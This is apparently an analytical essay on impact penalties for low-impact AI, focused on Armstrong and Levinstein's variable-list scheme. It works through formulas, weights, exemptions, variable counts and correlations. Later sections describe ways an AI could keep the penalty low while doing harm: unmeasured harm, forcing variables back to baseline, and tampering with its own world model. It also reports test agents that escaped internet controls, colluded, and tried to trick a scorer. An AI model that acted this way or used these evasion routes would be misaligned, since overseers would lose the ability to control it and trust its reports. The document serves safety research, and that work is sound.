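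It also needs a common scale. The coins share one, but a billion-dollar change in GDP is 1,000,000,000 in its own units and a large drop in Dhaka's air pressure is 10, so GDP would determine the maximum every time. Designers could divide each change by the amount the variable ordinarily varies, but one that hardly ever varies would then get an enormous weight. Arbital describes a similar mistake in a penalty proposed on a whiteboard, a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero in some imaginable universes. The denominator alarmed the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort on making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller.

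Alternatively, designers could use the total variation distance for each variable separately, which always lies between 0 and 1 whatever the units. The drawback is that a variable's score can't keep rising as the change gets larger. If both forecasts are accurate to within a few billion dollars, a plan that cuts a country's GDP from $500 billion to $450 billion already scores almost 1, and a plan that destroys the whole economy can't score much more.

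### Effects that nobody can predict

The AI's smallest actions disturb the air, and after some weeks the disturbance changes where storms form. Armstrong dealt with this in 2012 by having the AI estimate a cell's probability first with the AI on, then with it off, and only then subtract. A direct estimate of the difference would be large, because a hurricane would strike somewhere else than it would have with the AI off, even if the AI could not predict where.

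Suppose a hurricane will strike exactly one of 20 coasts, and turning the AI on re-randomizes which one. Each coast has a 5% chance of being hit whether the AI is on or off, so the differences are all zero and there is no penalty. But if someone compared a single world with the AI to a single world without it, the hurricane would strike different coasts 95% of the time.

This order of calculation still penalizes a hurricane that the AI causes on purpose. If the AI could steer the storm towards one coast, it might raise that coast's chance of being hit from 5% to 95%, a change of 0.9. Arbital raises the worry that an AI might decide that, since it will move all the air molecules anyway, it may as well move them somewhere useful. That reasoning fails when the penalty is on changes in forecasts and the AI can predict the result.

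Naiff and Goel's formula finds the largest gap between two particular worlds and then averages, which is the wrong order. Suppose the AI's presence changes how 100 fair coins land but not their chances. Any two particular worlds will almost certainly disagree about at least one coin, so the largest gap is almost always 1 and the average is almost exactly 1. Every plan therefore gets nearly the same penalty, even doing nothing, once heat from the AI's computer has changed how the coins land.

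Averaging each variable before subtracting would remove the reshuffling, but it can miss changes in risk. An economy certain to produce $500 billion has the same average as one with equal chances of producing $250 billion and $750 billion. Comparing the full forecast for each variable, using the total variation distance, would detect this difference and still ignore the reshuffled coins.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that the impact penalties of the time measured the AI's effects against one specific course of events instead of comparing forecasts in this way. In a chaotic environment, that makes everything the AI does look drastic. They proposed comparing probabilities that average over all outside disturbances, and they knew of no one who had implemented the idea.

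The less the AI can foresee, the more this protects harmless actions. In Armstrong and Levinstein's close election, the apricot breakfast had no impact because Alice's chance of winning was the same in both forecasts, for instance 50%. If the AI understood the voter well enough to know that apricots would raise Alice's chance to 90%, the same breakfast would count as a change of 0.4. The AI could serve biscuits instead, but if it foresees thousands of such consequences, there may be no breakfast that avoids them all.

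Lindner and colleagues expect highly capable predictors to favor doing nothing for this reason. They reject limiting what the AI can predict, because it has to predict its side effects to avoid them. Coarse variables help only partly, since small disturbances can grow large enough to change them, as happens in the weather. An advanced AI might also benefit from changing how it represents the world. If it did, its designers would lose control over how coarse its variables were.

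Arbital also discusses whether a penalty on foreseeable effects would let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The answer depends on which variables are in the set. Suppose a poison gives each of a city's ten million inhabitants an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. If the set contained one variable per person, the largest change in any variable would be 0.0001. But the poison would kill about 1,000 people, and the AI can predict that total without knowing who they would be. If the city normally has 80,000 deaths a year and the number varies only by chance, the total variation distance for the city's death toll would be about 0.92. If the forecast for the toll could easily be wrong by 2,000, the distance would be only about 0.20. Totals can therefore reveal harm to people the AI can't identify, but only when the harm is large compared with the uncertainty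 about the total.

### A task that moves the variables

A factory can make a thousand paperclips without noticeably changing any variable in a well-chosen set, but many useful tasks would change some of them. Arbital's example is a cure for cancer, which would lower death rates, reduce hospitals' income, and raise the world's population and so its use of resources. All of these effects count as impact, even though they are either the reason to want the cure or direct results of it. An AI might even kill other people to keep the death rate level and avoid the penalty.

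The ceiling on probability-based penalties makes this worse. Suppose a country expects 500,000 deaths next year, give or take 5,000, and the cure would prevent 100,000 of them. The forecasts with and without the cure barely overlap, so the change is almost 1. A war that killed five million people would also score almost 1. If task utility runs from 0 to 1 and μ is above 1, the AI will not cure cancer, because the penalty would be greater than anything it could gain. If μ is below 1, the cure may be worthwhile, but it would bring the penalty so close to its maximum that also causing the war would add almost nothing.

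A penalty that measures changes in multiples of the usual forecasting error can distinguish the cure from the war, because the cure changes the death toll by 20 times the error and the war changes it by 1,000 times. But if only the largest change counts, the AI that finds the cure could also change every other variable by up to 20 times that variable's usual forecasting error without increasing the penalty. An AI with an ambitious task could therefore do more harm without adding to its penalty than one that makes paperclips.

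### Lowering the penalty weight

The most obvious way to get useful work out of a low-impact agent is to adjust μ. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a procedure in which the designers start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it a little at a time until the AI does something that increases its task utility.

Armstrong and Levinstein do not consider lowering μ in steps especially safe. Designers have little idea what the right value is, so they don't know how large the steps should be. The AI could do nothing for a million steps, and the next step could take μ past the safe range to a value at which the AI is dangerous.

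The width of the safe range depends on the available plans. In the paperclip factory, ordinary production might have a task utility of 0.999 and an R of 0.01, while a takeover might have a task utility of 0.99999 and an R of 0.5. (These figures and those in the table below are invented.) The AI does nothing if μ is above 99.9, makes paperclips ordinarily if μ is between about 0.002 and 99.9, and takes over if μ is lower still. The ceiling on task utility makes the safe range so wide that the designers could hardly miss it.

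A harder task may have no safe range. Suppose the AI can develop a modest treatment for cancer, with a task utility of 0.4 and an R of 0.5, or take over the world's laboratories and hospitals, with a task utility of 1 and an R of 1.

| μ | Do nothing | Modest treatment | Takeover | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.10 | Do nothing |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.10 | Takeover |
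| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | Takeover |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Takeover |

The AI switches from doing nothing to taking over as μ falls below 1. Lowering μ in smaller steps would not help, because the AI does not choose the modest treatment at any value of μ. It would do so only if the treatment had a higher ratio of task utility to R than the takeover, but the treatment's ratio is 0.8 and the takeover's is 1.

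This is a general weakness of adding a penalty with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove it for a simple case in *Position*, a paper about training neural networks. The goal is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The best permitted answer is the x at which sin x equals the limit. Suppose someone instead minimizes cos x + c sin x, where the fixed weight c plays the part of μ. If c is less than 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, which is above the limit. If c is greater than 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is far lower than it needs to be and cos x is as large as possible. No value of c gives the best permitted answer. The lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) also warn that weighted sums tend to select extreme solutions and are risky when nobody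 knows the shape of the trade-off beforehand.

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, searching for a weight that would remove half of a neural network's connections took seven full training runs. An unsuitable weight there wastes computing time, but any trial with a powerful AI could release it. In the *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) benchmark, which tests agents for side effects, no weight was clearly best because heavier penalties nearly always reduced performance.

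Ramirez and colleagues recommend setting a hard limit on R. In the cancer example, designers could tell the AI to maximize task utility while keeping R at or below 0.6, and it would choose the modest treatment. They could start with a limit of zero and raise it slowly, and the measured impact of the AI's plan could never exceed the current limit. That removes the sudden jump in R, though it doesn't help if a dangerous plan has a low R.

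The designers would also need to be careful how they enforced the limit. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate their argument with a method that adjusts the weight automatically, raising it while the solution exceeds the limit and lowering it while the solution is below the limit. The weight typically starts at zero, which is dangerous because changes then carry no penalty. An AI could use such a method safely only if it finished adjusting the weight before acting on any of its plans.

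Naiff and Goel point out that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that some tasks have a safe range at all. If people can tell that the AI has done something, they will report it and comment on it, and the news might influence the development of AI, economic policy or even philosophy. If the AI can predict those effects, it must either do nothing or have a large impact.

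### Exempting what the AI is for

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that although people cannot list every harm in advance, they have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want. So designers could leave that benefit out of the penalty. For the cancer cure, the crudest way would be to delete death rates, population and hospital income from the variable set, but then mass killing would no longer directly raise the penalty. Designers would keep more of that protection if they split deaths by cause and deleted only deaths from cancer.

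Arbital argues that a broader exemption, covering everything that follows from completing the task, would allow too much. If the task is to paint cars pink and the AI uses paint made of self-replicating machines, the machines' spread would be exempt as a consequence of the paint job. Designers could instead approve a short list of effects, such as people feeling healthier and the population growing, and penalize the rest, though choosing the list may require value judgements.

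Armstrong and Levinstein's own first method exempts a message. Suppose the AI's only intended output is a message O, such as the recipe for a cancer drug. The designers set up another system that sends a random message if the AI stays off, so that O has some chance, however small, of appearing in either case. The penalty then becomes

R = max_w |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|

This compares a world in which the AI wrote the recipe with a world in which the random system happened to produce the same text. In both worlds people read the recipe, make the drug and stop dying of cancer, so these effects cancel out. The tiny chance of a random system writing the recipe doesn't matter, because the formula covers only cases where it did. Anything the AI does by another route still counts. If it copies itself onto rented computers while the doctors are reading, demand for computing rises only in the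 first world.

The message can still be dangerous. Because the formula ignores every effect of O, the AI incurs no penalty for a recipe that also creates a plague, or for text that persuades its readers to give the AI more power. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and present the method as a way of confining the risk to a single channel.

The next method removes the message's blanket exemption and instead exempts an announcement of success. The designers first put a substitute in the box that can send a sensible message if the AI stays off, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. A sensible message is then no longer evidence that the AI is on. This step alone would lead the AI to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more. So the designers also choose an announcement A, which they will make only if the advice turns out to be good,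 and replace O with A in the formula.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a random selector picks one instead. A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening without the AI. The penalty compares a world in which the AI gave good advice with one in which the selector was lucky. The owners get equally rich in both, so their wealth adds nothing to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes a success that could have happened anyway much more likely.

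Using A as a condition is safer than using it as a goal. An AI whose goal was to bring about the announcement could force its owners to make it. As a condition, A only selects which worlds without the AI to compare against, and those worlds contain no AI with a reason to fake the announcement. If the AI bankrupted 999 companies to make its choice the winner, the resulting world would look very different from one where the winner was picked by luck. The stock example is also safer than a free-form message because naming one stock in a thousand conveys only about 10 bits of information, too little to encode a plague recipe. The penalty still ignores whatever normally follows from success, including any harm the owners do with their money.

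Armstrong and Levinstein warn that A must not be too unlikely without the AI. Suppose the chance that a random message contains a working cancer cure is 10⁻¹⁵, and the chance that someone announces a cure by mistake or as a hoax is one in a million. Among the worlds where the AI stays off and a cure is announced anyway, the cure is real in only about one in a billion. So in the comparison world, people still have cancer but believe, for the moment, that they don't. Because the penalty measures departure from that world, it would be higher for an AI that actually cured cancer than for one that produced a false announcement. With the stock pick and the same one-in-a-million chance of a false announcement, an announced success is real 99.9% of the time. But the odds worsen quickly if the designers want several successes, since the chance of three winning picks in a row is one in a billion.

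Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing a task between AIs when the desired result is very unlikely to happen by luck. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and people want to hit it with a laser. A single low-impact agent would refuse to help, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. So the designers build two AIs, each of which cares only about the worlds in which the other is off. One calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical coordinate. In the worlds each AI cares about, the laser misses anyway because the other coordinate is missing, so providing the right number has little impact. Both AIs are almost certain to be on, so both provide the right number and the laser hits. Each still has a reason not to escape or hide anything dangerous in its coordinate. The arrangement fails if the AIs can move around and see each other. Each would then have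 to act as though the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the AIs' behaviour to become undefined.

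## How many variables it takes

Whichever formula designers use, the penalty works only if the set has enough variables that no harmful plan can leave them all unchanged. Armstrong's headings implied twenty million variables in 2012 and twenty billion in the later paper. Armstrong and Levinstein did not explain the increase or derive either figure.

The paper's only argument for large numbers, in a footnote, is that the number of cells (combinations of values) grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. The number of cells doesn't justify millions of variables, since eighty variables with ten possible values each give 10^80 cells. An AI also doesn't need luck to land in the right cell, because doing nothing keeps the variables near their baseline values. It only needs a plan that leaves them alone and does its harm elsewhere.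 The point about satisfying every constraint at once is stronger, but designers can use it to work out how many variables they need only if they know how likely each one is to reveal a harmful plan.

### A model of escape

Nobody appears to have published a calculation of the number needed. A simple model, made here for illustration, at least shows what the answer depends on. Say that a variable exposes a plan if the plan changes the variable's forecast so much that the penalty outweighs anything the AI would gain. Suppose that each variable exposes any given harmful plan with probability q, independently of the other variables. The plan escapes one variable with probability 1 − q, so it escapes all n of them with probability

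(1 − q)^n

If q is 0.001, a harmful plan has about a 90% chance of escaping 100 variables, a 37% chance of escaping 1,000, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping 10,000.

A powerful AI can consider a great many plans, though, and it needs only one that escapes. If it searches M harmful plans, it should expect to find M(1 − q)^n escapes. That number falls to 1 when n is about

n ≈ ln M / q

where ln M is the natural logarithm of M. For a trillion plans (M = 10^12), ln M is 27.6, so with q = 0.001 the designers need about 27,600 variables. With fewer, the AI will probably find an escape. Even with exactly that many, the chance of at least one escape is 63%, and reducing it to 1% takes another 4,600 variables.

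The required number of variables grows only with the logarithm of M because each new variable removes the same fraction of the remaining plans. With q = 0.001, every 693 variables cut the surviving plans in half. If the AI searches twice as many plans, the designers need 693 more variables, and if it searches a trillion times as many, they only have to double the list.

The value of q matters much more.

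| Chance that a variable exposes a plan (q) | Variables needed for 10^12 plans | Variables needed for 10^24 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,760 | 5,530 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27,600 | 55,300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 27.6 million | 55.3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.8 billion | 5.5 billion |

The "millions if not billions" of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein asked for could be about right or far more than necessary, depending on a probability that nobody has measured.

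In practice q would differ between variables. A plan's chance of escaping them all is then approximately e^(−S), where S is the sum of their q values, so the designers need S to be greater than ln M. Thirty thousand economic and social variables with a q of 0.001 add 30 to S, which is enough for a trillion plans. A billion weather readings, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing a plan, add only 1.

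Thirty thousand is also roughly the size of the set made by splitting population and output figures for 217 economies. That set would be large enough if each figure had a q of 0.001 and all were independent, but they are not independent, because populations and outputs rise and fall together within countries and between them.

### Variables that move together

Suppose a set includes the price of steel in Shanghai and the price in Rotterdam. A plan that leaves one price unchanged will probably leave the other unchanged, so tracking the second adds little protection. The effective number of variables is the number of independent variables that would constrain the AI as much as the correlated set does.

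Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, reviews several ways to estimate how many independent dimensions a set of correlated variables amounts to. One of the more cautious is the participation ratio:

effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of variables varies together. Any set of variables can be described as a mixture of uncorrelated patterns, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one of those patterns. The effective number is high when many patterns have equal shares of the variation, and close to 1 when one pattern accounts for nearly all of it. Del Giudice advises rescaling variables with unrelated units, such as GDP and air pressure, to the same variance.

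Four rescaled variables are enough to show how the formula behaves.

| How the four variables vary | Eigenvalues | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16/4 = 4 |
| One pair in lockstep, the other two independently | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 16/6 ≈ 2.7 |
| Two separate pairs, each in lockstep | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 16/8 = 2 |
| All in lockstep | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16/16 = 1 |

Most real cases fall between perfect correlation and independence. If the two steel prices have a correlation of 0.9, their correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, and the two prices together count as about 1.1 variables.

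Even weak correlations put a ceiling on the effective number of variables. Wang, Mai and colleagues recorded activity in about 2,000 small regions of the brains of zebrafish larvae (*The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*). As they included more regions, the participation ratio rose and then levelled off. They explain this with a formula that applies to any large set of variables whose average squared covariance doesn't shrink as the set grows. For rescaled variables, the ceiling is 1 divided by the average squared correlation.

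If the average squared correlation between variables is 0.02, the set is equivalent to at most 50 independent variables, however many it contains. A typical correlation in such a set is about 0.14, which would be hard to see on a graph. A hundred of these variables are equivalent to about 34 independent ones, a thousand to about 48, and a million to just under 50.

With q = 0.001, a harmful plan goes undetected by 50 independent variables about 95% of the time, so an AI facing the million-variable set would probably succeed with the first harmful plan it considered. Adding more variables of the same kind would not help. To make the set act like 27,600 independent variables, the designers would have to lower the typical correlation between variables to about 0.006.

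In an extreme case, *Spatiotemporal Reconstruction of Global Radiation from Sparse Sensor Sequences* (2025) uses simulated daily radiation doses at 65,341 points around the world over 8,400 days. Each dose depends only on a fixed map and the sun's activity. The participation ratio is 1.000, so all the points count as a single variable. Real readings would also vary with local conditions, but a planetary grid can contain far less information than its size suggests. Meteorologists have long known this about the atmosphere. *Estimates of Spatial Degrees of Freedom* (Fraedrich, 1995) used the same ratio to count independent patterns in monthly weather data, and designers could apply it to the billions of readings in a weather archive before deciding how many to include.

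The participation ratio reduces a set of eigenvalues to one number, so different sets can have the same ratio. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the sets 7, 7, 1 and 9, 3, 3 both have an effective number of 2.27, although the first has two strong patterns and the second has one. The effective number also depends on the formula. Del Giudice analysed 30 personality traits in more than 600,000 Americans and got 10.8 from the participation ratio and 17.5 from a formula that gives less weight to the largest eigenvalues.

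### Eight factors in 134 series

FRED-MD, the catalogue of American economic data, shows how much overlap to expect in a set of published statistics. In their 2015 paper introducing it, McCracken and Ng found that eight factors, meaning hidden influences that many series share, explained 47.6% of the variation in 134 monthly series. The first factor, which mostly reflects industrial production and employment, explained 15.9%. The second, which mostly reflects interest-rate spreads, explained 6.9%, and the third, which mostly reflects prices, explained 6.6%. The other five each explained between 2.4% and 5.1%.

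These shares give a rough estimate of 20 for the effective number of the 134 series. The effective number equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, and McCracken and Ng don't list the shares beyond the eighth pattern, so the estimate depends on how the remaining variation is spread. If it is spread evenly over the other 126 patterns, the effective number is about 23. If it is as concentrated as possible without any pattern exceeding the eighth's 2.4%, the effective number is about 18.

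The factors explain at most 10% of the variation in 22 of the 134 series, including those for real-estate loans, clothing prices and fuel production. McCracken and Ng note that there is a case for dropping these series, because noisy data can worsen the estimates of the factors. For an impact penalty, there is a case for keeping them, because the series that share the least variation with the rest can add the most independent constraints.

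That is true only if their independence reflects something real. Del Giudice points out that measurement error weakens correlations and so raises the effective number. A random number generator would look like an ideal addition to the set because it is independent of every other variable, but it would never expose a harmful plan.

The effective number also becomes harder to estimate as the set grows. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is highly biased when there are few observations. FRED-MD had 807 months of data in March 2026. A covariance matrix estimated from 807 observations has at most 806 eigenvalues above zero, so the estimated effective number for a million series over that period could not exceed 806, even if the series were all independent. Chun and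 colleagues offer a corrected estimate that reduces the bias, and designers with a very large set would need something like it.

### Correlations in unusual times

All these correlations come from ordinary history, and they might not hold if an AI were taking over factories or governments. Economic relationships can change even without such an AI. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021) found that it took two factors to describe 112 British economic series between 2009 and 2015, four from then until 2020, and seven to nine during the pandemic. For the United States, *Detection and inference of changes in high-dimensional linear regression with non-sparse structures* (2024) identifies three dates when the relationship between FRED-MD's series and the growth of industrial production changed. It links the last two, allowing for some error in the dates, to the financial crisis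 of 2007–2009 and the pandemic.

Variables that are usually correlated can still constrain an AI separately if its actions break the correlation. The price of steel and industrial output normally rise together, so in historical data they count as little more than one variable. If an AI buys steel for hidden factories, the price rises but the official output figure does not. The AI then has to find one way to hold the price down and another to keep output normal. A penalty that compares joint forecasts could also detect the broken correlation, even if neither variable had moved far by itself.

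Unusual actions can also link variables that are close to independent in ordinary data, such as bus fares in Oslo and the rice harvest in Bangladesh. If both figures pass through software that the AI has broken into, it can keep both at their baseline values by tampering once. A million historically independent readings could then give no more protection against such tampering than a single reading.

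The escape model requires the variables to detect harmful plans independently of one another. Correlations in past data are only a rough guide to whether they do, because economic history contains almost no examples of such plans.

The model also assumes that all harmful plans are equally easy to expose. Suppose one in a billion works through something that none of the variables measure. An AI that searches a trillion plans will find about a thousand of these, and adding more variables of the same kind will not expose any of them.

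### What a longer list costs

Suppose the designers do find millions of variables that are nearly independent. The AI can't calculate exactly how much a plan changes each forecast, so every estimate will contain some error. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the largest of a thousand errors will be about 3 standard deviations, the largest of a million about 4.8, and the largest of a billion about 6.

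A penalty based on the largest change would then treat an idle AI as if it had moved some variable by 6 standard deviations. The designers could ignore all changes smaller than that, but the AI could then move every variable by almost that much without penalty.

Extreme values are much more common in economic data than on a bell curve. McCracken and Ng treated a value as an outlier if it was more than ten interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data). On a bell curve, such a value would be more than 13 standard deviations from the median and would practically never occur. Yet their data contained enough of them that removing them reduced the number of factors from nine to eight. If the AI's errors followed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extremes more often than a bell curve, the largest of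 a billion errors would be about 600 standard deviations.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, requires that a measure leave no clever strategy for evading it, and that it not raise so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low impact. Tracking more variables helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. Del Giudice describes a similar effect in personality research, where almost everyone looks highly unusual if psychologists measure enough traits, though less so when the traits are correlated. Similarly, a million variables so correlated that they act like 50 will raise fewer false alarms if their errors are correlated too, but they will also catch fewer harmful plans.

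A test can miss a real change if its detection threshold is too high or it combines the variables badly. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) applies eight statistical tests to 119 FRED-MD series from 1960 to 2025 to look for a lasting shift in their averages. The two existing tests detected no shift, although the period includes the pandemic. All six new tests detected one. The two that add up squared changes dated it to April 2022, while the two based on the largest change and the two that adapt to the data dated it to June 2020.

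More variables also mean more computation. The AI has to forecast each variable once for the baseline and again for every plan it considers. For a trillion plans, that is about 3 × 10^16 forecasts with 27,600 variables and 10^21 with a billion. To track how a billion variables move together, it would also have to estimate about 5 × 10^17 correlations.

A practical AI would take shortcuts, perhaps by forecasting a few factors and calculating the individual series from them. The penalty would then barely respond to changes in series that the factors don't explain, such as the 22 in FRED-MD, even though these are among the most independent variables in the set.

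People also have to check that each variable on the list has a sensible definition and bin width, still exists, and doesn't differ merely because the AI is running. This takes considerable work even for a short list. In the first release of FRED-MD, 19 of the 134 series needed adjustments. When McCracken and Ng extended an earlier dataset by just 24 months, they had to track down series under new names and rebuild others from several sources. They concluded that the process is difficult if not impossible to automate, because two researchers who start with the same raw data can make different judgements and end up with different datasets.

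At ten minutes per variable, one person working 2,000 hours a year would take about 83 years to check a million variables and about 83,000 years to check a billion. The designers could give the job to another AI, but they would have to trust that AI's judgement about which variables are safe to include.

### Testing the list against people who have read it

Designers can't calculate the right number of variables without knowing q, but they can look for escapes directly. They could give the complete list, the bin widths and the penalty formula to people who had no part in writing them, and ask for harmful plans that would leave every variable close to its baseline. These people need to see the list because a capable AI would know it too, and would design its plans around it. A separate group would then forecast how each plan would affect the variables.

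Whenever a plan escapes detection, the designers add variables that would have exposed it, and others like them. They then check that a harmless plan, such as making a thousand paperclips in the ordinary way, still gets a low penalty. A new team looks for plans that escape detection under the longer list, and the process repeats until the teams stop finding any.

The designers would learn more if they first hid half of the list, for example by showing the team a random 30,000 of 60,000 variables. If the hidden variables expose most of the plans that get past the visible ones, more variables of the same kind are still useful. If those plans nearly always get past the hidden variables too, the designers have probably reached the limit of what this kind of variable can catch and need a different kind. Recording which variables each plan moves would also let them estimate q and how often the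 variables catch the same plans, without relying on correlations from economic history.

A list that passes could still be far from safe. Suppose the last team writes 3,000 plans and none escapes. At 95% confidence, as many as one in a thousand plans of that kind could still escape, so an AI that searched a trillion of them might find a billion escapes. Lowering the limit to one in a trillion would take about three trillion failed plans, and even that limit would apply only to the kinds of plans that people write.

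Armstrong and Levinstein warn that repeated patching ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be well before the idea is safe. Yudkowsky proposes a much stricter standard, the Omni Test. A measure passes only if it would still give a high score to every plan with a large influence on the future, even if the AI suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe. People can't work out all the plans such an AI would have, so a list that no human team can beat could still fail the Omni Test.

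## How a harmful plan can leave the variables unmoved

Armstrong and Levinstein, and critics of their scheme, have described several ways for an AI to do serious harm while R stays low. It can cause harm that no variable covers, hold the variables in place by force, corrupt the forecasts behind R, delay the harm until after the last date on the list, or share the work with other AIs.

### Harm that no variable covers

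In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skill under reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network.

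METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

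These agents had no impact penalty, so the incident doesn't show how a low-impact agent would behave, but it is a real event that designers can check their list against. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI, Hugging Face (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. None of this would change a country's population, the air pressure in Dhaka or the rotation of Io. The few dozen Hugging Face servers on which the agents ran code would barely affect the amount of computing capacity rented worldwide.

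The attack would not show up in GDP either, since a bin 1% wide covers $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Even if the agents had destroyed the company and its full price had counted as lost output, the loss would have been less than a twentieth of one bin.

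The coarse variables most likely to move were those that respond to news. Zachary Basu, a journalist at Axios, ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI (*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and spent more on security. These changes followed from the discovery of the break-in rather than the break-in itself, so an AI that expected nobody to notice would forecast none of them. If the set consists of public statistics, an AI that expected to be caught could lower its penalty by hiding this kind of harm better.

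Reviewers can look for gaps in the list of variables by describing a harmful event and asking which forecasts it would change even if nobody ever found out about it. If it would change none of them, the list has a gap.

The obvious remedy is to add finer variables, such as the number of administrator accounts at each large company or the number of unauthorized programs running there. In the comments on his 2012 post, Armstrong said he thought it was very easy to come up with thousands of constraints, and that he wouldn't know where to begin looking for a loophole in a few million. A reader replied with computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that one way to design software is to make it so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies. Armstrong granted the point but maintained that the lack of an obvious flaw was still some evidence in the scheme's favour. His main worry was that designers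 might not find enough good variables to cover every kind of misbehaviour.

Finer variables also bring back the problem of detecting the AI itself. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, so a worldwide count of break-ins would differ from the baseline whenever the test ran, even if every agent stayed within bounds. The designers would have to count break-ins on the test machines separately from those elsewhere. This works only because they already know which machines the agents may attack.

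### Holding the variables in place by force

A penalty for changing the variables also gives the AI a reason to stop them from changing. Yudkowsky raised this objection in the comments on Armstrong's 2012 post. He expected that an AI under a coarse-grained penalty would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the butterfly effects of its own existence and force the world back onto its baseline path. He thought any huge penalty defined over the whole world would lead the AI to exert a lot of power.

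Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and kills other people to keep the death rate level, which would do the same thing on a smaller scale. Tracking deaths by cause would expose the plan, since cancer deaths would fall while other deaths rose.

Armstrong agreed that Yudkowsky's outcome was possible if no variable detected the nanotechnology and the penalty averaged the deviations. He proposed including many chaotic variables and penalizing the largest deviation at any moment. The AI would then be penalized for seizing the world even if it undid the changes afterwards. An AI clever enough to predict its own effects on the chaotic variables would foresee a large deviation under every plan except doing nothing, so it would do nothing. He admitted that this would not protect against some kinds of "miracle science".

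His reply is stronger than it first appears. The penalty ignores butterfly effects that the AI can't foresee, so the AI has no reason to cancel them. Holding a chaotic variable still would even raise the penalty, because it would change the forecast. Without the AI, a month-ahead forecast of Dhaka's air pressure covers a range of values, but if the AI controlled the weather and fixed the pressure at 1008 hPa, its forecast would be a single value. To avoid this penalty, the AI would have to make the weather as unpredictable as it would be without the AI.

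An AI that already ran the world could keep the variables unmoved while carrying out a harmful plan, so Armstrong and Levinstein later conceded that the penalty has to catch the AI before it makes sweeping changes. Reviewers should therefore find the first date on which each plan changes the forecast for any variable. If people can no longer stop the AI by that date, the list of variables has failed, even if the variables change afterwards.

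### Corrupting the forecasts behind the penalty

More varied instruments make it harder for an AI to falsify the readings its designers rely on. But the AI calculates the penalty R with its own model of the world, so if it can alter the model, it can alter the penalty. Suppose it plans to corner the steel market, and its model links its purchases to the price of steel. If it deletes that link, the model forecasts the same price whether the AI is on or off, and the plan no longer incurs a penalty for the price, even though every instrument still works and no variable has been removed from the list.

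Armstrong and Levinstein discuss this among the known problems with their approach, but they first argue that it shouldn't matter. The AI has to judge the plan "delete the link, then corner the market" with its current model, before it changes anything. That model predicts that the price will rise, so the plan gets a high penalty. For the same reason, the AI should make sure that any later version of itself is at least as committed to low impact.

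Armstrong and Levinstein do not find this fully reassuring, because it depends on how the designers define the forecasts. If the definition amounts to "the output of that box over there", the AI can satisfy it by physically changing the box. If a separate step prepares the data before the forecasting module receives it, and the designers define R sloppily, changing that step could also change what R means. Their more general worry is that R is a number the AI computes from its own beliefs, not a utility function, and they expect an agent whose goal isn't a utility function to change the goal if it can.

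Naiff and Goel think an AI has more reason to tamper with its world model than with its reward. Falsifying its reward signal only gains it a high score, while falsifying its forecasts lets it pursue its task in the real world by means that the penalty would have ruled out. Their own version of the twenty billion questions assumes that the AI doesn't do this, and they found little research on the problem. They also point out that a model can go wrong without tampering, because the AI's idea of low impact may drift away from what people mean by it as its understanding of the world changes.

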